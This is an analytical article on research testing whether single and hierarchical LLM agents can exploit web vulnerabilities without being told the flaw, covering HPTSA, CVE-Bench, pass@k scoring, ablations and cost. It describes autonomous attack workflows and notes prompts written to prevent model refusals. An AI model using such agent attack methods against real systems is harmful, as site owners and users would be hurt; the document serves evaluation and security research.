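# Can teams of AI agents find and exploit software flaws they have not been told about?

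## What "zero-day" means when an AI agent is tested

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, such as copying customer records, logging in as administrator or running a command on the server. Naming a flaw or finding the line of code that contains it is not yet an exploit. People who find flaws usually report them to the maker, who writes a patch. Many of the flaws then go into the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each one a number and a short description.

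Language models can now attempt this kind of work without a person directing each step. The model runs as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program called the scaffold gives it a task and tools, typically a browser and a command line. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Researchers call this loop ReAct. An attack may take ten rounds or a hundred.

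In early tests, AI agents did far worse when nobody told them what the flaw was. To address this, a group at the University of Illinois proposed in 2024 using a team of agents, in which a planner surveys the target and assigns parts of the job to specialists. Whether that closes the gap depends partly on what the tests measure, and much of the confusion about that comes from the word "zero-day".

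### Three meanings of one word

A zero-day can mean a flaw that only its finder knows about, so no patch exists. OpenAI used the word this way in August 2026 for two undocumented flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found the flaws using a model, and Google then fixed the problem and gave it a CVE number. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) uses the word the same way for more than 100 flaws that its authors found in open-source projects and reported to the owners. Google's fix independently confirms the Chrome finding. A report to an owner is weaker evidence that the flaw is real, since owners also receive reports of flaws that turn out not to exist.

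In research on language models, "zero-day" can also mean a flaw that became public after the cutoff date of the model's training data. Testers want these post-cutoff flaws because the model cannot have memorised them, even if they are widely known.

In its loosest sense, "zero-day" covers any flaw that the tester does not describe to the agent. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of 40 catalogued flaws in web applications, uses the term this way. In its zero-day setting, the agent gets a general task description and nothing about the flaw. The one-day setting adds the flaw's published description. OpenAI used the same "zero-day prompt configuration" when it ran the benchmark on its model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. The flaws in CVE-Bench all became public between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so a 2026 model's training data may well include their catalogue entries.

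An invented example shows how much these usages differ. Suppose a small company sells a program for booking tennis courts. In March 2022 a student discovers that the search box passes whatever a visitor types directly to the database. The company issues a patch, and a CVE entry describing the flaw appears the same month. Four years later a tester installs the old version on an isolated machine, gives an agent the address and tells it to break in, but doesn't mention the search box. Under CVE-Bench's rules this is a zero-day test, even though anyone can read about the flaw and any club that installed the update is safe from it. If the student had found the flaw after the model's training data ended, the model could not have learned about it in training, but the flaw would still be public.

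All three usages occur in the paper that made the topic known, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HPTSA, the first team of agents tested without a description of the flaws. In the abstract, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the agent ahead of time. In the background section, it is one unknown to whoever runs the software, and in the account of the benchmark, it is one published after the model's stated training cutoff. The 14 flaws in the experiment were published after the cutoff and not described to the agents, but they were not new. The paper lists a CVE number and a publication date for each, from 1 February to 24 May 2024.

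Within weeks, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that "the LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities" (*Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, blog post, 17 June 2024). He took "zero-days" to mean flaws that the models had not been trained on, and he asked readers to imagine such a system joined to another AI that does find new flaws in code. Several readers objected to the term. One quoted a RAND Corporation definition in which "zero" is the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. None of the 14 flaws qualifies by that definition.

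Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, misses this distinction and describes the Illinois work on agent teams as exploitation of "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". None of the 14 flaws fits that description. The same passage also mistakenly describes the open-source scanners in an earlier experiment as commercial. Someone who relied on the survey would conclude that teams running on GPT-4 were breaking into software through flaws nobody had seen before, which is a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

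An agent that gets no description still has general knowledge to work with. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the class of a vulnerability from the specific instance, which the agent has to find. Three classes often come up in tests on websites. In SQL injection, text that a visitor enters in a form reaches the database as a command. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker plants a script in a page and it runs in other people's browsers. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user never meant to make. With one of the 14 flaws, an administrator who clicked on a prepared file would unknowingly create a new menu on the site.

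The tester also decides whether the agent may read the source code, which is called white-box testing, or may see only how the program responds, as a stranger attacking a website would, which is called black-box testing. OpenAI's run of CVE-Bench was black-box. Agents can also find information about the flaws through search engines, and Zhu and colleagues manually confirmed that theirs did not.

### Counting successes

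The same agent can fail on a target in one run and succeed in the next, so testers make several attempts. The usual score is pass@k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula, for models that write short programs. If the tester makes n attempts on a target and c of them succeed, then for that target

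pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The average over all targets is the reported score.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts on one website and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 2/10, or 20 percent. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. Chen and colleagues warn against putting the measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead, which would give 67 percent here and which they show is biased in general. With exactly five attempts per target, pass@5 is the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded.

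The choice of k matters a great deal because an agent can score high on pass@5 and still be unreliable on pass@1. Zhu and colleagues treat pass@5 as their main measure because an attacker needs to get in only once. OpenAI prefers pass@1 for CVE-Bench, partly because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect.

### With the description and without it

An April 2024 experiment raised the problem. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in software that they could rebuild in a sandbox. Fourteen came from the CVE list and one from a 2017 academic paper. Most were in websites, and the others were in Python packages and software for running containers. Eleven became public after the training data of their GPT-4 model ended in November 2023. The agent was a 91-line ReAct loop with a browser, a terminal, web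 search, a file editor and a code interpreter, but no planner or sub-agents. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

When the agent had the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, a pass@5 of 86.7 percent. On average, 40 percent of single attempts succeeded. Nine other models exploited none, and neither did the open-source scanners ZAP and Metasploit, although the scanners could not run on several of the targets. GPT-4 failed on one flaw because the agent could not navigate the site's JavaScript menus. The other flaw it missed had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with an English prompt. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that were published after its training cutoff, so memorization does not explain the result.

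Fang and colleagues then removed the description, and the score fell to 7 percent, or one flaw out of 15. The fall is clear, but the 7 percent figure is imprecise because a second success would have doubled it.

They also counted how often the agent at least named the right flaw. It did so for five of the 15, and exploited only one of those five. (For post-cutoff flaws they give a rate of 55.6 percent, which fits five out of nine but no whole number out of their 11.) They conclude that uncovering a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but finding the flaw does not seem to have been the whole difficulty. If it were, an agent that had found the flaw should do about as well as one that had read the description, and this one failed four times out of five. A CVE description tells the agent more than what kind of flaw to look for. The entry that Zhu and colleagues reproduce for a WordPress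 teaching plugin also gives the affected versions, the kind of check that is missing and what an attacker can do as a result. Removing the description therefore means that the agent has to find the flaw itself and has much less guidance on how to exploit it.

These results are for GPT-4 in early 2024, and single agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent at pass@1 on a subset of 34 CVE-Bench tasks, without the description or the source code. The 7 and 90 percent figures can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of flaws, but the 7 percent is out of date as a measure of what a single agent can do.

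### Why a lone agent got stuck

Fang and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the context fills up. A model works from a window of text with a fixed maximum length, and whatever its tools return goes into that window. The average run fed the model 347,000 tokens (fragments of words) and produced 1,700, because the tools kept returning full pages of HTML or terminal logs. In one successful attack on a WordPress site, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps navigating the site. Agents averaged 21.3 steps without the description and 24.3 with it, although one would expect them to take many more without it. The researchers suspect that the length of the window was part of the reason.

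The other explanation is that the agent did not abandon a failed line of attack. Given a site with a CSRF flaw and no description of the flaw, it sensibly began by listing candidates such as SQL injection and XSS. It then typically chose one and kept trying variations of it without going back to the list. An agent that spends its whole run on SQL injection will not find a CSRF flaw, however skilled it is.

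Both explanations came from reading the agent's runs and counting its steps. The researchers did not test them experimentally, for example by enlarging the window or forcing the agent to switch. Better evidence came in February 2026 from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 200 failed runs from five systems built for penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses). In 18 percent of the failures, the agent lost information it had already found, such as a password it needed later. In 16 percent, it committed too early to one path. This supports both of the 2024 explanations, but together they cover only about a third of the failures. Missing tools, malformed commands and gaps in knowledge made up 42 percent. In another 12 percent, the agent kept surveying the target and never attacked. Three of the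 five systems already divided the work among several agents, so the sample was not limited to agents working alone.

Deng and colleagues expect that limited context windows will matter less over time, but that agents will still struggle to decide which path to follow and when to drop it. Windows have grown to a million tokens, so designs that save space are losing their value, whereas the difficulty of choosing a path lies in the task itself. They have their own system to promote, which estimates how hard each path is. Their distinction is also not entirely consistent, since they count forgetting among the failures that persist even though they expect window size to stop mattering. Still, if they are broadly right, the lasting case for a team of agents has to rest on better search, because newer models supply extra room for text anyway.

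In 2024, a team of agents seemed likely to solve both problems. A planner could keep the list of candidate attacks, while each specialist could start with an empty context window and stop when its own kind of attack had failed. Fang and colleagues had suggested adding a planning module and sub-agents, and two months later several of them co-wrote the HPTSA paper, which tested the idea.

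## HPTSA, the first team of agents tested without a description

HPTSA is short for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents". Zhu and colleagues posted a preprint in June 2024 and published the finished paper in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The finished paper has more experiments and noticeably lower scores than the preprint. Its main results still come from GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in December 2023, so they show what a team of agents could do with an early-2024 model.

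### A planner, a manager and six specialists

The planner first explores the website, decides which pages to attack and what kinds of flaw to try there, and sends instructions to another agent, the manager. For example, it might judge the login page to be weak and tell the manager to concentrate on it.

The manager picks a specialist and sends it to a page. When the specialist stops, the manager gets the record of what happened. It can then send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or try a different one. So a specialist in SQL injection never has to decide when to give up on SQL injection, which Fang and colleagues' lone agent did badly.

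Three of the six specialists each cover one of SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery (CSRF). A fourth covers server-side template injection, in which the server runs a visitor's text as part of the template it uses to build pages. A fifth operates the open-source scanner ZAP, and the sixth is a generic web-hacking agent that handles whatever the others do not cover.

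All six can use an automated browser, a command line and file tools. The SQL specialist also has sqlmap, a program that tests for SQL injection automatically. The specialists share a prompt template, which the researchers adapted for each of them, and most have documents to consult. Zhu and colleagues chose the documents by hand. Their appendix lists 15 texts: four each for SQL injection, XSS and CSRF, two for template injection and one for the generic agent. Judging by the titles, these are general guides such as textbooks, tutorials and conference talks, and none is about a particular flaw in the test. (The main text claims five or six documents per agent, which is more than the appendix lists for any of them.)

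The scaffold also removes the tags for images, styling and the like from each web page before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues did this to save money, because HTML made up most of the tokens. It must also have left more room in the context window. A single agent could benefit from this just as much as a team, but Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the single agent in their comparison did.

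### A run on flusity-CMS

flusity-CMS is an open-source program for managing the content of a website, and two of the 14 flaws in the test are in it. One is the CSRF flaw that makes an administrator's browser create a menu without the administrator's knowledge. The other is an XSS flaw in an add-on for picture galleries. Zhu and colleagues describe one run in which the team exploited both.

The manager began with the XSS specialist and told it only to look for XSS flaws. On its first try, the specialist logged in with an account the researchers had supplied, never opened the administration area, and returned a list of ideas. On its second try, it opened the administration area and published a post with a script in it. The script worked, but this was not the XSS flaw in the catalogue. On its third try, it went through the menus, found the gallery add-on and exploited the catalogued flaw.

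The SQL specialist ran next, again with general instructions, and failed three times. It tried the login page each time, and later also tried the form for creating posts and two search features inside the administration area.

The manager then called the CSRF specialist and gave it the narrower job of working on the menus and actions in the administration area. On its first try, it created a menu by hand and checked that it had appeared. The specialist then exploited the catalogued CSRF flaw by preparing a file that would repeat the same steps in an administrator's browser. Its other two tries targeted the form for creating posts and failed.

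Zhu and colleagues take this run as evidence that the team combines what different specialists find. In their reading, the failed SQL attempts showed the manager that it should send the CSRF specialist to the administration area. The sequence fits that reading, but the XSS specialist had already been in the same area twice, so the information may equally have come from its successes. Repetition also helped, since two out of three tries went to the wrong form even with the narrower instructions. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version of the team in which the manager could repeat runs but not read about them, which would be needed to separate the effect of repetition from that of shared findings.

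Fang and colleagues used this CSRF flaw as their example when they explained how a lone agent gets stuck on one kind of attack. The team of agents got past it, which is the closest the evidence comes to a before-and-after comparison on a single target. The test slightly favors the team, because four of the 14 flaws come from the earlier study and the researchers designed the team after studying how a lone agent had handled them.

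This one run included nine tries by specialists, whereas a lone agent's attempt is a single try. An average team run cost $4.39 in model fees, compared with $3.52 for the lone agent in the earlier study, so the team did not cost nine times as much, which would have made comparing scores per attempt unfair. The lone agent was tested on a different set of flaws and was given a description of each one.

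### Fourteen flaws and a human judge

The test included only flaws that were in open-source web software and became public after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended. Each flaw needed a specific trigger, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. The researchers also had to carry out each exploit by hand first, which ruled out flaws in versions that nobody can install any more.

Four of the 14 flaws that passed are rated critical in the catalogue, three high and seven medium. The affected programs include a ticket-reservation system, a mail server and a service that watches web pages for changes. The flaws vary a lot in what they let an attacker do. One lets anyone download any customer's invoice from an online shop, while the one in the mail server lets an attacker run their own code.

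Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the programs in a sandbox so that no real users were at risk. After each attempt they read the trace, a log of everything the agents did, and decided whether the attack had exploited the flaw. A human reader can recognise a success that an automatic check would miss. But the judges had also built the system, and they report no independent check of their verdicts.

The standard for success seems to have been strict in one respect, because only the catalogued flaw counted. On flusity-CMS, the XSS specialist's second attempt put a working script on the site's main page. That might have been enough for an attacker, but it did not exploit the catalogued flaw.

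### What the team scored

With GPT-4, the team scored 42 percent on pass@5 and 18 percent on pass@1. The main comparison was with the lone agent of Fang and colleagues, running on the same model without a description. The team scored 2.0 times as high as the lone agent on pass@5 and 4.3 times as high on pass@1.

Zhu and colleagues report percentages and ratios rather than counts. If each of the 14 flaws got five attempts, each set-up had 70 attempts, and only certain counts fit the reported figures. The table gives the counts that fit best, including those for three reduced versions of the team.

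| Set-up | Successful attempts, out of 70 | Flaws exploited at least once, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Team without the documents | 6 | 5 |
| Team with one generic agent in place of the specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Lone agent without a description | 3 | 3 |
| Specialists used at random, with no hierarchy | 1 | 1 |

The same lone agent was also tested with the description, and its pass@5 was then about 1.8 times the team's, which fits 11 of the 14 flaws. That is eight more than the three it exploited without the description. Working as a team without the description added three flaws, closing a little over a third of the gap. However, the informed agent also had the addresses of the vulnerable pages, so its lead reflects more than the description.

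The scanners ZAP and Metasploit exploited nothing. Fang and colleagues had already pointed out that these scanners cannot exploit flaws on their own, so a test that counts only exploits puts them at a disadvantage. MetaGPT, a multi-agent system for general tasks, is a more interesting comparison. It also scored zero, so dividing the job among several agents is evidently not enough. Zhu and colleagues think HPTSA did better because of how its agents cooperate. They describe MetaGPT's structure as linear, whereas HPTSA's manager chooses the next specialist based on what has happened so far. They may be right, but the two systems also differ in their tools and documents, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of structure.

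The team also depended heavily on its model. When the open models Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced GPT-4, the team exploited no flaws. These models often repeated the same wrong approach, which the manager was supposed to prevent. They also refused more often than GPT-4, and Llama refused 31 percent of the time.

More surprisingly, the team did no better with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that came out about a year after the flaws became public. It scored 36 percent on pass@5 and 16 percent on pass@1, which is one flaw fewer than with GPT-4. o3 refused only 2.9 percent of the time, so refusals don't explain the result. In 30 percent of its attempts, it copied commands from the supplied documents without adapting them to the site, and so repeatedly requested pages that did not exist. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their design needs a model that can adapt to its surroundings. An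 equally plausible explanation is that they had fitted the scaffold to GPT-4, since they changed only the opening of the prompt for o3. Under either explanation, guidance that helped GPT-4 seems to have hindered o3.

At $4.39 per run and a success rate of 18 percent, each successful exploit cost $24.4, which is 2.8 times the figure for the lone agent with descriptions in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues compare this with $75 for a human expert, assuming $50 an hour and an hour and a half to explore a site. But the $24.4 figure counts repeated break-ins at the same site, which gain an attacker little. For about $307, the cost of five runs on each of the 14 sites, the team exploited six different flaws, or about $51 per flaw. Someone who stopped after the first success on each site would pay less, but would still pay for every failed run on the other eight. The estimate also leaves out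 the time people spent reading traces to learn whether an attack had worked. Zhu and colleagues say that the figures do not represent the full cost of a real attack.

### Which parts of the team mattered

To see what each part contributes, Zhu and colleagues reran the system with one part missing, which is called ablation. In one version, a single generic agent replaced all the specialists. In another, the specialists lost their documents. In the third, the specialists kept their tools and documents, but the system used specialists at random, with no hierarchy above them.

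Without the hierarchy, the system's pass@1 was 13 times lower than the full team's and its pass@5 was six times lower, which fits a single success in 70 attempts. The lone agent without a description succeeded three times. The undirected specialists did worse than this one generalist, even though they had better tools and reading material. The counts are too small to rank the two with any confidence, but they provide no evidence that specialisation helps without direction.

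This result is the strongest evidence Zhu and colleagues give for their conclusion that the hierarchy is necessary, but random choice is a weak baseline. They describe the condition only briefly. If each attempt sent out one specialist picked at random from the six, it would be the right one about one time in six, and bad assignment alone would cut 13 successes to about two. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference between two successes and one. On that assumption, the result shows, unsurprisingly, that sending the right specialist matters, but leaves open whether doing so takes a planner. A simple program that sent every specialist to every page in a fixed order would also get the right one there eventually. The experiment did not test whether a planner beats such a program at the same cost, which would be more useful to know.

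Replacing the specialists with one generic agent, still directed by the planner and manager, cut pass@1 by a factor of 2.1 and halved pass@5. This reduced team exploited three flaws, the same number as the lone agent, but succeeded in about six attempts, compared with the lone agent's three. These counts suggest that the planner and manager made a generalist more reliable, but that the team could exploit a wider range of flaws only when it had specialists.

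Removing the documents also cut pass@1 by a factor of 2.1, but pass@5 fell by only 20 percent, or about one flaw, so the documents mattered mostly for reliability. They may also explain part of the team's 4.3-fold advantage over the lone agent, because Fang and colleagues list no such documents among the lone agent's resources. A team without documents succeeded in about six attempts and the lone agent in three. That is about a two-fold advantage, and a few lucky runs could account for much of it. Nobody tested a lone agent with all 15 documents and the stripped-down web pages.

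### How much 14 flaws can show

The team's two scores do not fit together in the way one might expect. If every attempt on every site had the same 18 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.18)^5 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The measured figure was 42 percent. (As an estimate of pass@5 this formula is biased, as Chen and colleagues showed, but here it only describes what equally hard targets would look like.) The shortfall means that successes clustered on some targets. On the counts in the table, scattering 13 successes at random over the 70 attempts would on average reach about nine different flaws. It would reach six or fewer less than one time in a hundred.

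The team succeeded in about 13 of 30 attempts, or 43 percent, on six of the flaws and failed all 40 attempts on the other eight, so the overall rate of 18 percent does not describe its chances on a typical site. An attacker or a defender therefore cannot assume that the team would get into any site given enough attempts. More attempts would make little difference on the sites where it already did well, and might make none on several of the others. But five failures do not prove that the team could never exploit a flaw, since a team with a 10 percent chance per attempt would still fail five times in a row 59 percent of the time.

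The small number of targets is a bigger limitation. The team's success on six of 14 flaws gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 67 percent by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The lone agent's three of 14 gives about 8 to 48 percent. The ranges mostly overlap, so the results are compatible with the team having a large advantage or hardly any.

Comparing the two systems flaw by flaw would be a sharper test, since both faced the same 14, but Zhu and colleagues do not list which flaws each one exploited. In the best case for the team, it exploited the same three flaws as the lone agent and three more. Even then, if a coin toss had decided which system exploited each of the extra three, the same system would have got all three one time in four. Pass@1 looks more convincing, with 13 successes against three, but attempts on the same site tend to succeed or fail together,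 so 70 attempts on 14 sites provide much less information than 70 attempts on 70 sites.

The team's advantage was probably real. There was good reason to expect it, the ablations point the same way, and the run on flusity-CMS shows the mechanism at work. But 14 flaws are too few to support a figure as precise as "4.3 times better."

The 14 flaws are also not a random sample, and a confidence interval does not account for bias in how they were chosen. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to open-source web software may have biased the selection. Requiring a clear trigger that the researchers could reproduce themselves may also have biased it, because this excluded flaws that depend on a complicated installation.

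### What the researchers supplied

The agents had no description of the flaw, but Zhu and colleagues adapted the prompts for each vulnerability so that the agents had "the necessary information, such as a user account, to execute the attack". On flusity-CMS, the account gave them access to the administration area, which contained both catalogued flaws.

Giving the agents an administrator's account can reasonably be defended. Anyone can install open-source software on their own machine, log in as administrator and study it before attacking somebody else's copy. A CSRF attack works through the browser of an administrator who is already logged in, so the attacker needs to know the administration area but does not need a password to the victim's site. For other flaws, the account gives the agents a real advantage. In every case, an agent that receives an administrator's password can also guess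 that the flaw is somewhere behind the login page.

The appendix does not reproduce the prompts, so outside readers cannot judge how much else they revealed. It says only that they included statements intended to prevent refusals, the general task, each agent's role, and what the agent should know about its tools. The test is close to what its name implies if the adaptation was limited to a username and password, but not if it also steered the agents towards a part of the site.

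The choice of specialists also helps the team, though less obviously. Of the 14 flaws, four are XSS, three are SQL injection and two are CSRF, so the specialists' classes cover nine. None is a template injection, so one specialist had no target. The remaining five, which include a faulty permission check and a shop's leaking invoices, were left to the generic agent. The three covered classes are among the most common on the web, so anyone building such a team would probably pick them without having seen the list. Even so, the team's score depends on the mix of flaws. If a benchmark consisted mostly of faulty permission checks, the specialists would have little to do, and the version with a single generic agent might do just as well.

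Zhu and colleagues describe three successes in detail, two on flusity-CMS and one on an XSS flaw in changedetection.io, the service that watches web pages. All three fall within the classes of flaw that the team's specialists were built to exploit. The changedetection.io flaw was on one particular page, which the agents reached only after several failed tries. Three examples out of six are too few to show that the team could exploit only those classes, but they also give no evidence that it could exploit others.

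### Pages that no link led to

Zhu and colleagues also analyse two of the failures, both caused by a vulnerable address that is hard to find. The first flaw, in the ticket-reservation system alf.io, involves an endpoint (an address at which the program accepts requests) that doesn't appear on the website or in the public documentation. The generic agent never found it. The second is a SQL injection in the administration panel of a Sourcecodester program. That page also has no visible box to type in, so nothing about it suggests an attack through typed text.

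The earlier study by Fang and colleagues also included the alf.io flaw. In that study, a lone GPT-4 agent that had the description exploited the flaw in at least one of five attempts, so a GPT-4 agent was capable of the exploit. The team failed at an earlier stage because it did not know that the address existed.

This is a limit of the design, because a planner can only assign pages it has seen, and it finds pages by following what the site displays. Adding specialists does not help if none of them reaches the right page. The team missed the Sourcecodester flaw, for example, even though it had a specialist with a dedicated tool for SQL injection, the class this flaw belonged to. Zhu and colleagues suggest having specialists work on particular types of page and searching for hidden addresses, if necessary by brute force, which means trying large numbers of likely names. Ordinary software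 can do this systematic search without a language model, but HPTSA did not include it. Access to the source code, which HPTSA also lacked, would help too, because the code contains the addresses that the site never displays.

A manager can change the line of attack, as it did on flusity-CMS, but dividing the work among agents does not solve the separate problem of incomplete exploration. If the planner at the top misses part of the target, the agents below it miss that part too.

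### Changed figures and unreleased code

Many descriptions of HPTSA use the preprint's higher scores. In that version, from June 2024, Richard Fang and four co-authors reported a pass@5 of 53 percent and a pass@1 of 33.3 percent, gains of 2.7 and 4.5 times over the lone agent. *AutoPentest* (2025), which presents another multi-agent system for security testing, still quotes 53 percent on 15 "so-called 'zero-day vulnerabilities'". Anyone comparing HPTSA with a newer system should check which version's scores the comparison uses.

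The preprint is inconsistent about the number of flaws and the success rate. Its text gives 15 flaws but its table lists 14, although 53 percent fits eight out of 15 and no whole number out of 14. Its cost section divides $4.39 by a success rate of 18 percent, but its results section gives the rate as 33.3 percent. At that rate, each success would have cost about $13. The later paper uses 14 flaws and a success rate of 18 percent throughout.

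The test also changed between the preprint and the published paper. Two critical flaws in Dolibarr and Zabbix replaced two in the preprint's table, one in a WordPress plugin and one in the reporting tool Reportico. The SQL specialist gained sqlmap, which the preprint had left out because it ran into a ten-minute time limit on OpenAI's platform. In the preprint, replacing the specialists with a generic agent cut pass@1 by a factor of four and pass@5 by 27 percent. In the published paper, it cut pass@1 by a factor of 2.1 and pass@5 by 50 percent. The published paper does not explain these differences. Some may result from the new list of flaws, since changing two of 14 targets can shift a score considerably. Only the published paper includes the test without a hierarchy, which is the main evidence for the planner.

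Outsiders cannot settle any of this by running the system, because Zhu and colleagues have not released the code or the prompts. They cite the risk of misuse and say that OpenAI asked them to keep the agents confidential. That decision is defensible for a program that attacks websites, but it means that nobody outside the group can check the hand-judged successes, see what the prompts gave away, or run the same system with a newer model. The closest thing to a second trial is the group's own test of a later version, T-Agent, on the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench.

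## CVE-Bench, where the team met 40 critical flaws

In CVE-Bench, which the same group published in 2025, a program checks which attacks worked. The researchers did this by hand for HPTSA. Zhu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare T-Agent with two agents that work alone.

The flaws come from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE entries. All 40 are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, which counts as critical. Only four of the 14 flaws used to test HPTSA had that rating. Eleven of the 40 are in WordPress or its plugins. The researchers spent five to 24 person-hours on each flaw, installing the application and carrying out the exploit themselves, so every task has at least one known solution.

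### Eight ways to succeed

An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight goals. The goals are to make the website stop responding, read files on the server, create a file there, change the database, read a secret table in it, log in as administrator, give an ordinary account more privileges, or make the server send a request to a forbidden address. A grading program runs beside each application and checks for these effects. For example, it detects a changed database by checking whether the checksum of one table has changed.

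This rule is more generous than the one for HPTSA, where only the catalogued flaw counted. On CVE-Bench, an agent that finds an easier way into the application gets full credit. But an exploit whose effect is not on the list gets no credit, so the benchmark can miss real successes, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

In the zero-day version, the agent gets the application's address, the eight goals, the administrator's username and an ordinary user's login details. The researchers print two of these task descriptions in full, and neither contains a clue to where the flaw is. This is an improvement on HPTSA, whose unpublished prompts the researchers had adapted to each flaw. In the one-day version, the agent also gets a description of a particular flaw and instructions to exploit it.

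### Three agents on GPT-4o

All three agents ran on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 30 rounds per attempt.

T-Agent keeps HPTSA's arrangement of supervisors above specialists. It has specialists for SQL injection, template injection and XSS, plus a generalist and an agent for the ZAP scanner. The published list lacks HPTSA's CSRF specialist. Cy-Agent is a single agent that acts, reads the result and updates its memory. It comes from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles in which the player must retrieve a hidden string. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent from 2023. In each round it summarises what it just saw, criticises its own reasoning and plans the next step.

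The researchers told AutoGPT to stop only when the grading program confirmed a success, but Cy-Agent had to judge for itself whether an exploit had worked and could announce success only once. AutoGPT could therefore keep working after wrongly judging that it had finished, which may have helped it as much as its self-criticism did. Zhu and colleagues credit the self-criticism and do not discuss the difference in instructions.

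### Which percentages hold

The paper gives two incompatible versions of its main result. In the results section and the conclusion, the best agents exploit 13 percent of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25 percent in the one-day setting. In the introduction, 13 percent is T-Agent's score with five attempts in the one-day setting. Out of 40 flaws, 13 percent is five (12.5 percent, rounded up) and 25 percent is ten.

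Most other accounts agree with the introduction. A summary of Daniel Kang's April 2025 talk on behalf of Zhu and colleagues puts the zero-day rate at 10 percent. *PenForge* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that earlier agents usually exploited at most four flaws, or 10 percent, without the description. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10 percent in the zero-day setting and 12.5 percent in the one-day setting, both with five attempts. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives the same one-day figure.

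The other pair of numbers, 13 and 25 percent, may be left over from earlier results. An earlier copy of the paper by Zhu and colleagues has the same pair next to a chart whose axis runs to 30 percent, which would be an odd scale if the tallest bar were 12.5 percent. Their conference slides give "up to 13%" without naming a setting, so they don't resolve the discrepancy. The better-supported figures are four flaws out of 40 without the description and five with it.

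According to *PenForge*, the team, T-Agent, exploited four flaws in the zero-day setting. AutoGPT, a general lone agent, also exploited four, and Cy-Agent, a specialised lone agent, exploited one.

The one-day result is more surprising, because descriptions of the flaws raised the best score on CVE-Bench by only one flaw. In the April 2024 experiment, a lone GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws once it had their descriptions. CVE-Bench's applications and goals were evidently hard for GPT-4o even when it knew what was wrong with the program. Because both CVE-Bench scores are so low, the difference between them is weak evidence of how much an agent loses by having to find the flaw itself.

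### Why AutoGPT did better without the description

AutoGPT exploited more flaws without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it sometimes came across a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one in the catalogue. Exploiting the easier flaw counted as a success because an agent only has to achieve any one of the eight goals. An agent with the description is told to exploit a particular flaw, so it may use its 30 rounds on a hard target and miss an easier one.

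The researchers' example is a payroll program with a catalogued SQL injection on an inner page. AutoGPT tried several kinds of attack on the front page without success, then found a different SQL injection in the login form and got in as administrator. The researchers say agents tend to concentrate on login forms, which helps when the form is weak and otherwise wastes the attempt. But the example does not quite fit the explanation, because they also say this run took place in the one-day setting. If so, AutoGPT found the easier flaw despite having the description of the harder one.

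The effect may also be very small. If AutoGPT exploited four of the 40 flaws without the description, it exploited at most three with it, and a difference of one flaw could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the team's score was one SQL tool

In 68 percent of its successful zero-day attacks, T-Agent read the secret table in the database. None of AutoGPT's successful zero-day attacks did this. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the SQL specialist's automatic tool, sqlmap, which can find a weak input and extract the data with little help from the model.

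The published rates give a rough estimate of the team's results. *PenForge* reports that T-Agent succeeded in 8 percent of single attempts, which would be 16 of 200, with five attempts at each of the 40 flaws. If all 16 successes were on the same four flaws, the team succeeded in 16 of its 20 attempts at those and failed in the other 180. About 11 of the 16 would be database access. Those 11 would require at least three flaws, so SQL injection probably accounts for three of the four. The specialists in XSS and template injection contributed little, if anything.

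Cy-Agent also tried sqlmap on most of the tasks but exploited only one flaw, so having the tool was not enough. Some of the team's success therefore came from the specialist's skill with the tool, or from the supervisor sending the specialist to the right place.

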